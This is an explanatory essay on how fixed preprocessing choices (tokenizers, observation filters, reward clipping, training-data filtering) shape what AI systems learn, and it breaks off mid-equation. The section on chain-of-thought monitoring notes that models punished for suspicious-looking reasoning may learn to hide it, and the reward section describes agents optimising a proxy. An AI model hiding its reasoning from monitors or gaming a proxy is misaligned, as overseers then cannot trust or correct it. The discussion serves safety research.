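# Fixed preprocessing choices in AI systems and the assumptions they build in

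## What fixed preprocessing is and how it limits learning

Engineers usually convert raw records into a form that a learning algorithm can use. They pick columns from a database, fill in missing values, shrink images or cut text into pieces. Where a system learns by trial and error, they also decide how many points each outcome earns. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025), a guide for researchers who build prediction models, defines preprocessing as all the steps that take a data set from its rawest available form to the form that the algorithm receives.

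Fixed preprocessing is any transformation of inputs, training data or rewards that engineers choose before training and that training does not change. In contrast, training may adjust billions of a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters.

Fixed steps can be learned from data as well as written by hand. Sauer and colleagues distinguish steps without parameters, such as taking the logarithm of a number, from steps whose parameters are estimated from the training data, such as filling each gap in a column with that column's average. After training, that same average must be used to fill the gaps in every later record. Anyone who recomputes it on new data, or skips the step, risks giving the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Published studies often fail to report these steps, so people who use a model developed elsewhere may be unable to avoid this mistake.

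### Four common kinds

Engineered features are quantities that people compute from raw records because they expect the results to be useful. A hospital might add up a patient's pain and nausea scores and pass only the total to the model.

Tokenization is the corresponding step for text. A language model works on numbered units called tokens, and a program called a tokenizer cuts text into these units using a fixed vocabulary. One tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another cuts it into "dog" and "s". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that before the model receives any data, the tokenizer has already determined how that data appears.

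An observation filter is a fixed rule that drops, merges or rescales what an agent (a system that acts in some environment) can observe. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind used a well-known one in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where they trained a network to play video games. Although they describe the network's input as raw pixels, they turned each color frame of 210 by 160 pixels gray, shrank it, cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 that roughly held the playing area, and let the agent observe only every few frames. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses gray frames of 84 by 84 pixels for Atari games.

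Reward shaping adds hand-designed rewards to the task's own reward so that an agent learns faster. Suppose a robot earns one point for reaching its charging dock. It may almost never get there by chance, so an engineer adds a tenth of a point for every meter of progress towards the dock.

### What no learner can undo

Wei and Wu (2026), in *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models*, set out the basic limit in a form that applies far beyond their own subject, the analysis of light spectra. Let x be a raw input, R the preprocessing map and g the part that learns. The whole system is f(x) = g(R(x)). Now take two raw inputs x and y that preprocessing turns into the same thing:

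R(x) = R(y)

f(x) = g(R(x)) = g(R(y)) = f(y)

The argument holds for any g, from a straight line to the largest neural network, regardless of how much training or data it gets. Inputs such as x and y are called collapsed inputs, and no learned part can distinguish them.

Collapses are easy to find once R is written out. A patient with a pain score of 3 and a nausea score of 1 has the same total as a patient with the scores reversed. The Atari recipe in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* computes brightness as 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. A pure red of strength 196 comes to 58.6 and a pure green of strength 100 to 58.7, so if the software rounds to whole numbers, both become gray level 59. Real pipelines chain several such steps, and later steps can't undo a collapse at an earlier one, for the same reason that g can't.

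The result is exact but narrow, because R(x) stands for everything the model receives. If the hospital passes on the patient's age along with the symptom total, two patients with equal totals but different ages are still distinct inputs, and a model may use age as indirect evidence about which symptom dominates. How often such evidence exists in practice is an empirical question.

Collapsing different inputs into one value can limit accuracy. Suppose a clinic's software records every temperature above 40 degrees Celsius as 40. One hundred patients have that record, and nothing else in the data tells them apart. Eighty need treatment A and twenty need treatment B, depending on how far above 40 their temperature was. A rule that uses only the recorded data can't distinguish these patients, so the best it can do is give everyone A, which is right for 80 of them. Giving A to a random 80 percent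 and B to the rest would be right for only 68 on average (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20). In general, among inputs that share a processed value r, the best possible accuracy is the share of the most common correct answer, or max P(a | R(x) = r) taken over the answers a. More patient records would make the estimate of the 80 percent limit more precise but would not raise the limit.

That calculation counts all mistakes equally. If withholding B from a patient who needs it does ten times the harm of withholding A, then giving everyone A causes 20 × 10 = 200 units of harm and giving everyone B causes 80, so B for everyone is better even though it is wrong more often. Because the software leaves the clinic with a single decision for all hundred people, the clinic has to judge how harmful each kind of error is to decide which patients will bear the errors.

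The clinic may never notice these errors. A test will show an error of 20 percent if its correct answers come from doctors who saw the true temperatures. But if the answers were produced from the database, using a guideline that assigns A to a recorded 40, every correct answer will be A. The model also outputs A, so the measured error is zero even though 20 patients still get the wrong treatment.

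### Lossy and lossless preprocessing

Preprocessing that collapses some inputs is lossy. Lossless preprocessing keeps all inputs distinct and changes only their form.

Filling a gap with the column average loses information unless the engineer adds a marker for missing values, because a patient with no measurement becomes identical to a patient who measured exactly the average. The common practice of centering and rescaling each input also loses information. For example, subtracting the middle value from each set of readings and dividing by the range turns both 1, 2, 4 and 12, 14, 18 into −1/3, 0, 2/3. Wei and Wu prove that an idealized normalization of this type maps two inputs to the same output exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They use the result to test whether a model's robustness comes from learning or only from its normalization.

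Collapsing different inputs into one is usually the purpose here. Two laboratories may record the same substance at different overall intensities, and a chemist wants the same answer for both. The loss of information does harm only when the task requires different answers for the collapsed inputs, as when a doctor needs the absolute level of a signal.

The two-line argument does not apply to lossless preprocessing, because g can in principle reverse R and then apply any function h of the raw input. But real learners do not search over all functions. Suppose a quantity depends linearly on the logarithm of income. Linear regression, which can only fit straight lines, can fit this relation exactly when given the logarithm of income but not when given income itself, although each number determines the other. An assumption that makes a learner favor some solutions before it has any data is called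 a prior or inductive bias, and a lossless change of form is one way to build in such an assumption.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Tokenizers show both kinds of preprocessing, and how a step can be derived from data and still be fixed. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem et al., 2026) calls byte-pair encoding (BPE) the de facto standard for tokenization. BPE began as a compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* so that translation systems with a limited vocabulary could handle words not seen in training.

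The algorithm starts from single characters, with a special mark at the end of each word. It counts every pair of neighboring units, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats until it has made as many merges as the engineer asked for. Sennrich and colleagues supply a toy corpus in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. With an underscore for the end mark, and ties going to the pair that comes first in the count, the first five merges are these:

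| Merge | Pair | Count | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The count of 9 in the first row is the 6 occurrences of "newest" plus the 3 of "widest". The count of 7 comes from "low" and "lower". The vocabulary began with ten letters and the end mark and has 16 units after five merges.

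The tokenizer splits a new word into characters, then applies the merges in the order the algorithm found them. "Lowest" does not occur in the corpus, but the merges reduce it to two sensible pieces, "low" and "est_". "Newer" is just as ordinary a word, but none of the five merges applies to it, so it stays in six pieces: n, e, w, e, r and the end mark. This difference comes from the word counts in a small corpus and the decision to stop at five merges, not from any decision to make "newer" harder to process than "lowest".

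Full-size tokenizers work the same way on far more text, and people make further choices in building them. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) groups these into the training data, the learning algorithm and the rules applied before the algorithm runs. If the data contains the typo "teh" often enough, "teh" is likely to become a token. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before they count pairs, so "New York" can never become a single token, however common it is. Some cut long numbers into groups of three digits, which turns "1337" into "133" and "7". *TokSuite* compares 14 tokenizers, whose vocabularies range from 259 units to more than 256,000.

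After this, the vocabulary is fixed. Most mainstream language models are trained with a tokenizer that was finished before their training began, and often it was made for a different model. Meta's OPT models, for example, use the tokenizer from OpenAI's older GPT-2. Alqahtani and colleagues criticize developers for reusing tokenizers by default and treating them as an afterthought, even when the old vocabulary suits the new language or subject badly.

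BPE merging is lossless, because joining the tokens restores the text, but the steps around it can lose information. The tokenizer software described in *SentencePiece* (2018) by default applies NFKC, a Unicode standard that replaces many variant characters with a plain equivalent, so "10²" becomes "102". Some tokenizers also reduce tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to one space, which removes indentation that code may depend on. The tokenizer of Google's T5 model cannot represent curly braces.

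Even so, lossy preprocessing is sometimes the better choice. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with the same design and sources of training text, varying only the tokenizer, and then gave them questions in decorative Unicode lettering. Accuracy averaged 53 percent lower than on plain versions of the questions. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11 percent, because that tokenizer applies NFKC, which removes much of the decoration before the text reaches the model. But this model cannot faithfully reproduce such lettering when a user wants it.

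Lossless recoding can also make prediction worse when a model can look back only a limited distance. In *Effective Context in Transformers*, Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026) consider a source that emits the symbols a, b, c and d, each depending only on the symbol before. They recode these as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a predictor guesses the next bit from the last three, a window that always contains one whole symbol. Suppose the window holds 101. If a symbol has just ended, the last one was b (01) and the next bit starts a new symbol. If a symbol is half finished, the last whole one was c (10) and the next bit completes a c or a d. The correct odds for the next bit can differ between these cases, but the predictor must make the same prediction in both because the window is the same.

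Fesharaki and colleagues prove that splitting symbols in this way never lowers the best achievable prediction loss and can raise it, even when the window nominally covers the same stretch of the original sequence. In the terms of f(x) = g(R(x)), recoding alone keeps different inputs distinct, but recoding and then cutting to a fixed window maps some different inputs to the same R(x). Grouping symbols into larger tokens can instead shorten the window a model needs. In one of their experiments, each binary symbol depended on the previous twelve, and a model that needed a window of twelve raw symbols could reach the same optimum with a shorter window of tokens.

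### Policies, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting, adds a second place where a fixed choice can enter. An agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

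Later rewards usually count for less. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a general overview of the field, the agent maximizes the expected value of the return

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The engineer picks γ before training, and the pick can decide what the agent prefers. Offered 1 point now or 1.1 points in 15 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 does better to take the point now, because the later offer is worth about 0.95. At γ = 0.999 the later offer is worth about 1.08 and waiting wins.

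An observation filter acts on the policy's input, so two situations that look the same after filtering get the same action, or the same action probabilities if the policy is random. Some situations look the same even without a filter. Murphy gives the example of a door that looks the same from many places in a building, each of which may require a different action. Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames together because one screen is not enough to understand the current situation.

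Changing the reward, by contrast, leaves every policy available but alters which ones training favors. Scores vary enormously between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. This clipping let them use one learning rate across several games, but they acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. If a game offers a choice between one target worth 200 points and two targets worth 10 points each, the single target earns ten times as many points as the pair. After clipping, it is worth 1 and the pair is worth 2, so, timing aside, training pushes the agent toward the pair. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) also trains on clipped rewards but reports results in the raw score, which at least lets a reader see whether clipping did harm.

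Some changes to the training data affect which model the training favors without changing the records the model receives in use. An example is repeating cases of a rare disease so that training gives the disease more weight. Other changes alter what the model predicts, such as turning a continuous outcome into two classes, "high risk" and "low risk".

### In what sense such a choice can embed misalignment

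A system is misaligned when it pursues or optimizes something other than what its designers or users want. The term describes some effects of preprocessing better than others. A model that confuses red objects with green ones is limited, but calling it misaligned adds little to calling it inaccurate. The term fits clipped rewards better, because training maximizes a quantity that differs from the score people care about, and further training makes the agent better at maximizing that quantity instead of the score. It also fits the clinic whose test answers came from a database. The clinic's staff want patients to get the right treatment, but they measure agreement with a rule applied to the recorded temperature, and that agreement is what they will improve if they try. The recorded temperature has become a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about.

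Embedding misalignment, in this sense, means creating a gap, before learning starts, between the training target and what the designers want. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the learning algorithm works perfectly. Not every fixed choice creates such a gap. A shaping reward may only speed up learning, and there is mathematical theory about which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

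People who accept all of this still disagree about what engineers should do. Some think engineers should use human knowledge to fix the choices by hand. Others think the system should learn its own preprocessing from data wherever it can. Still others think the choices are value judgements that somebody should have to justify, since they determine which differences between people or situations will count.

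Much of the dispute is about factual questions. One is whether a large enough model can use context or other inputs to recover information that preprocessing hides, or whether that information is lost. Another is whether a hand-made reward changes what an agent ends up pursuing or only how soon it learns. A third is whether the usual evaluations would show that a choice made before training is at fault, or whether an inspection of the model's internal workings would.

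## The case for fixing preprocessing by hand

Supporters of hand-made preprocessing argue that it helps with both learning and safety. No system can generalize from limited data without assumptions, and people often have good ones to offer. Developers can also make a system less dangerous by deciding in advance what it will never receive.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no inductive bias can only memorize its training examples. An inductive bias is any basis beyond those examples for choosing one generalization over another.

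A small example shows why. A doctor records whether each patient has a fever, a cough and a rash, and a learner must work out which patients have a certain disease. There are 2³ = 8 possible combinations of symptoms, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for dividing them into sick and healthy. The learner receives three cases:

| Fever | Cough | Rash | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
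| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no |

Five combinations remain unseen, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit the data. For a new patient with all three symptoms, 16 of those rules give "sick" and 16 give "healthy", and the same is true of every other unseen combination. More cases reduce the number of rules that fit, but they never break the tie for a combination that hasn't come up yet.

Now suppose the learner considers only rules that list symptoms a patient must have or must lack, such as "fever and no cough". The only such rule that fits the three cases is that everyone with a fever has the disease. With this restriction, the learner can classify all eight combinations from the same data.

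The restriction may also be wrong. In 1982 Utgoff and Mitchell warned that when a fixed language for describing concepts is inappropriate, the right concept may be impossible to describe and therefore to learn. No list of required symptoms can express "fever or rash but not both", so the learner above would never find that rule, however many patients it saw. Utgoff and Mitchell proposed a framework for extending the language automatically. Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not who should supply it or whether it should stay fixed.

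### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert proved a general version of this tie in 1996. If every possible relation between inputs and answers is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on inputs outside the training data. In the example, every method gets half of the unseen combinations right on average, even one that always guesses the opposite of what the cases suggest. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search and optimization in 1997.

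These no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a general-purpose method that works well in practice, because they average over all relations equally, and almost all relations are noise. A relation on n inputs is a list of n yes-or-no answers. Fewer than one in a thousand such lists have a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself, since there are too few short descriptions. Real data is far more regular than a typical list, so a broad preference for simple rules can work for text, images and medical records alike.

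The theorems also do not require the bias to come from preprocessing, because a network's design and training procedure favor some solutions over others too. An engineer who knows something about the problem can help, but engineers have to run experiments to find out how much a particular choice helps.

### What a tokenizer adds

Some of the best evidence comes from tokenizers. *An Analysis of Tokenization* (Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran, 2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial data from Markov sources. These are random generators in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. In one source, each symbol is 0 or 1 and differs from the one two places before it with probability 0.8.

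Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the symbol that came next. A predictor that uses the rule has a loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 per symbol. One that uses only the overall frequencies, which are equal, has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. Transformers trained on the raw symbols stayed at 0.693, and changing the number of layers or the size of the network did not help. With a BPE tokenizer of only 10 tokens, the loss soon came close to the optimum of 0.500, even in models with up to 70 times fewer parameters.

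With a tokenizer, the transformers still predicted from frequencies rather than context, but these were now frequencies of tokens instead of single symbols. When Rajaraman and colleagues fed a tokenized sequence of 2,000 symbols to a trained model, it gave almost the same probabilities for the next token at most positions. A token such as "0011" spans several symbols, so its frequency already reflects how they depend on one another.

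A simpler tokenizer makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose each symbol depends only on the one just before it, and the tokenizer cuts the sequence into blocks of r symbols, with a token for every possible block. A model that uses only block frequencies predicts the first symbol of each block without context and the other r − 1 with all the context they need. Its loss per symbol is approximately

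L(r) = (1/r) × H₁ + ((r − 1)/r) × H

where H₁ is the loss from symbol frequencies alone and H is the best possible loss. With H₁ = 0.693 and H = 0.500, the loss falls to 0.549 for blocks of four and 0.520 for blocks of ten.

Blocks of ten already need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tokens, many of which may rarely occur. BPE instead adds tokens for frequent strings. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that some tokenizers learned from data, including a variant of BPE, need far smaller vocabularies than the block method to come near the optimum. They also construct tokenizers that compress their training text well but work badly on new text.

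These sources are much simpler than language, and the raw symbols contain all the information the tokens do, so the failure lies in training. In earlier work that Rajaraman and colleagues cite, transformers on a simpler kind of Markov source also began by predicting from frequencies, but eventually learned the rule. The result is strong evidence that a tokenizer can make learning much easier, but weaker evidence that a transformer needs one. Rajaraman and colleagues describe training the tokenizer and the model together as the ideal, which developers give up because it is hard to do efficiently.

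### Which benefits matter on real text

Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, looked for the same advantage in English. They trained byte-level models, which receive text as single bytes (one for each unaccented English letter), and imitated the effects of a subword tokenizer one at a time. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 steps on educational web pages. They compared the models by bits-per-byte, a model's total prediction loss on a text divided by the text's length in bytes.

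| Possible benefit of subword tokens | How Gigant and colleagues imitated it | Effect on the byte-level model |
|---|---|---|
| More text in each training step | Packed four bytes into each position | Large gain |
| Knowing where subwords end | Added end markers to the input | Large gain, but only while the markers were present |
| Knowing where subwords start | Added start markers to the input | Smaller gain, some of which lasted without the markers |
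| More vocabulary parameters | Added about 70 million parameters for short strings of bytes | Small gain |
| Distances counted in subwords | Gave all bytes in a subword the same position number | Some gain while present, little afterwards |
| Loss averaged over subwords | Changed the formula for the loss | Very little |
| Predicting a whole subword at once | Trained the model to predict the next subword | Worse |

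Gigant and colleagues packed bytes together for the first 50,000 training steps, which let the model cover four times as much text for the same computation. They then switched to ordinary byte-level training, and the model soon overtook one trained on single bytes throughout.

The end markers helped partly because they revealed some of what the model had to predict. The tokenizer looks ahead in the text before placing them and always starts a new piece at a space, so a byte without an end marker can't be followed by a space. Start markers reveal nothing about later text, so the lasting gain from them is better evidence that subwords are useful units for learning a language.

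Both findings support using a tokenizer, but they give less support for keeping it fixed. Any method that shortens the sequence could save computation in the same way, and networks that learn where to cut text, such as H-Net, aim to do so. Some benefit from the start markers and the packed bytes also remained after Gigant and colleagues removed them, which suggests that a model may need this help only early in training. The experiments covered one model size in detail and only English, where subwords match meaningful parts of words fairly well. Models may benefit less from such markers in languages that build words differently.

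Catherine Arnett (2025), in *There is no such thing as a tokenizer-free lunch*, a post on the Hugging Face website, disagrees with critics who want to do without tokenizers. Arnett argues that this is impossible because so-called tokenizer-free methods still divide text into units and rely on a fixed vocabulary. Byte-level models, for example, usually depend on UTF-8, a human-designed standard that uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. Arnett also thinks tokenization's bad reputation discourages people from studying and improving it.

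Arnett is right that some human choice always comes first, but some choices restrict a model more than others. A byte vocabulary fixes much less about where words divide than a list of 100,000 merged strings does. Alqahtani and colleagues object that when the tokenizer stays separate and static, how text is cut and how the model represents it can't adapt to each other.

### Keeping dangerous material out of training

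For safety, a developer may want to limit what a system can learn, especially if it is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Developers often teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo this with a little more training, called fine-tuning. Removing the dangerous material before training may work better, because the model then has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back.

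In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to remove text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. The milder filter did the same in that phase, but in a shorter final phase it used a small neural network to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This cut the share removed there from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Running the blocklist and the neural network took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

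To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers on the original test scores 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second version in which a model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

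O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to undo it quickly, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

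In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is little protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, because the test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

A more basic weakness is that removing training documents changes only the learned part g in the formula f(x) = g(R(x)). R stays the same, so a user can still supply the missing facts in the model's input. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions together with a research summary that contained the answer, and the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text. A company that keeps its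 model's weights private could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted researchers access to a database of the missing facts.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that developers can filter more precisely by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. This helps because a document about another subject may contain a few dangerous sentences, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

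Their largest model, trained with the medical tokens removed, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering out whole documents instead raised that fraction to about 1/30. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger systems. But medicine is a broad subject with a lot of text about it, and a narrow dangerous skill may be harder to separate from useful ones.

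Another worry is that a model may have to learn about harmful material to refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation because their models learned to refuse medical questions better with token filtering than without it.

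### Filtering in a large commercial model

Many developers filter training data for more modest purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and postpones filters for particular harms until future models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters announced in October 2026.

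Moonshot had noticed that its model got better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the skill to security material in the general text used midway through training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, giving it up to three attempts to write a working attack on each.

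Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model 81 percent, and the older Kimi K3 33.3 percent. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new training would have added, or about a sixth.

The filter looks better when judged by Moonshot's stated aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, a much narrower goal than making the model harmless. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored lower than that, but would have scored higher without the cuts. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders find flaws in their own software, so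 removing more of the skill would have made the model less useful to them.

Two differences may explain why filtering achieved so much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts came after K3's original training. The subject matter also differs. Someone very good at reading and writing code can work out much of how to attack it, and Moonshot wanted to keep that general skill. Rare facts about viruses are easier to filter out than an ability that grows out of ordinary programming. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

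### Reasoning that people can read

Text tokens offer a separate safety benefit, because people can read them. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that developers should check this text for signs that a model is about to misbehave, and should take care to preserve their ability to do so.

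There is reason to expect a transformer's written reasoning to be informative, because the model can carry out only a limited number of successive operations for each token it produces. In a longer calculation, it must write down intermediate results and read them back as input, so the text serves as its working memory. On a hard enough task, some of its reasoning must therefore appear in the text.

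Turning each step into a token also discards much information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Researchers have built models that pass such states to the next step without converting them into words. This might make reasoning more efficient, but nobody could simply read it. Korbak and colleagues consider that a reason to be cautious about such designs, even if they perform better.

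They also describe readable reasoning as fragile. On easier tasks, a model may not need to write down the reasoning that matters. Training that rewards only correct final answers may let the text drift from ordinary language, and training that punishes suspicious-looking reasoning may teach a model to hide it.

Korbak and colleagues' argument is a reason to keep a model's reasoning in words. Even where that reasoning stays readable, the argument does not favor BPE over other ways of splitting text, whether fixed or learned. A model that produces single bytes, or learns its own way of grouping them, can also write plain English.

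## The case for learning the preprocessing

Supporters of learned preprocessing accept that every learning system needs assumptions, but they want as few as possible to come from people. They point to a long history of hand-designed steps that helped at first but then fell behind methods that learned the same steps from data.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of this view. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power are the most effective in the long run. He argued that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use the extra power pull ahead in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. The two methods that seem able to use more computing power without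 limit are search and learning.

Sutton's examples include chess and speech recognition. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, systems based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones.

Sutton argues that developers should build in methods for finding structure, but not the structure that people have already found. The learner would therefore still have some assumptions built in. His argument is only about performance, so it is not an objection to filtering out dangerous text, which developers do to reduce some of the model's abilities.

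People who build byte-level language models apply the lesson to tokenizers. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) calls tokenization a barrier to models that learn everything from raw data. One complaint is that tokenization wastes computation. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard language model uses the same amount of computation for every token. The tokenizer therefore determines how much computation each part of the text gets. A predictable word ending gets as much as a surprising name if each is one token.

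### From fixed features to learned ones

An early example is the perceptron, a learning machine from the 1950s. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed a version whose input is a grid of black and white points. Fixed yes-or-no tests, called predicates, each examine some of the points. The machine multiplies each result by a learned weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights but not the predicates.

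Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine cannot tell whether the number of black points is odd unless at least one predicate examines every point in the grid. The simplest case has two points, with one predicate for each that tests whether it is black. Let a and b be the weights and t the threshold. The machine then needs all of the following:

No black points: 0 ≤ t

One black point: a > t and b > t

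Two black points: a + b ≤ t

The second line implies that a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the third line.

Suppose a machine must decide whether the number of black points among n points is odd, and none of its predicates examines more than k points. Rearranging the black points does not change whether their number is odd, so the machine's total, averaged over all arrangements, stays on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of black points. It must cross the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n, but a polynomial of degree at most k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

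The predicates in the two-point example lose no information, but the learned part can only add up their results. A network that learns its own intermediate features can solve the problem, though researchers had no widely used way to train such networks until the 1980s.

Learned features overtook hand-designed ones in computer vision in 2012. Until then, researchers had usually described images with hand-designed features such as SIFT, which summarizes the directions of edges in a small patch, and trained a classifier on these descriptions. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton instead trained a neural network on the pixels. In that year's ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses at the main object in each photograph, the network missed it in 15.3 percent of the images. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, missed it in 26.2 percent. Krizhevsky and colleagues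 still used some fixed preprocessing, first resizing and cropping every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels.

### How H-Net learns where to cut text

A text has four or five times as many bytes as tokens, so running a large transformer on every byte takes a lot of compute. Hwang and colleagues' H-Net shortens the sequence by grouping the bytes inside the network.

First, a small encoder turns each byte into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the bytes before it. H-Net then compares each position with the previous one. It multiplies the current vector by one learned matrix to get q_t and the previous vector by another to get k_{t−1}, and computes a boundary score:

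p_t = ½ × (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

H-Net compares neighboring vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The score is (1 − cosine)/2, so a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.1 and a cosine of −0.4 gives 0.7. H-Net starts a new chunk wherever the score is at least 0.5, because neighboring vectors should differ most where the context changes.

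H-Net keeps only the first vector of each chunk and passes these vectors to the main network, a transformer with most of the parameters. To return to one vector per byte, it repeats each output until the next boundary and adds the encoder's vector for each byte. A small decoder then predicts the next byte. Because the decoder receives the encoder's vector for every byte, a badly placed boundary doesn't necessarily make two different texts identical, but the main network does receive less detail.

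Boundaries are hard to learn because each one is a yes-or-no decision. Networks learn through tiny changes to their parameters, and a tiny change rarely moves a boundary. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's output ẑ_t with the blend for the chunk before it, z̄_{t−1}, according to the chunk's boundary score P_t:

z̄_t = P_t ẑ_t + (1 − P_t) z̄_{t−1}

If a chunk's score is 0.6, the result is 60 percent the chunk's own output and 40 percent the earlier blend, so a small change in the score changes the prediction. When Hwang and colleagues removed this blending, the compression rate fluctuated severely during training and predictions got much worse.

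H-Net could still keep nearly every byte, which would be slow, or discard nearly all of them. To prevent this, Hwang and colleagues add 0.03 times the following term to the training loss at each stage of chunking:

L = N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

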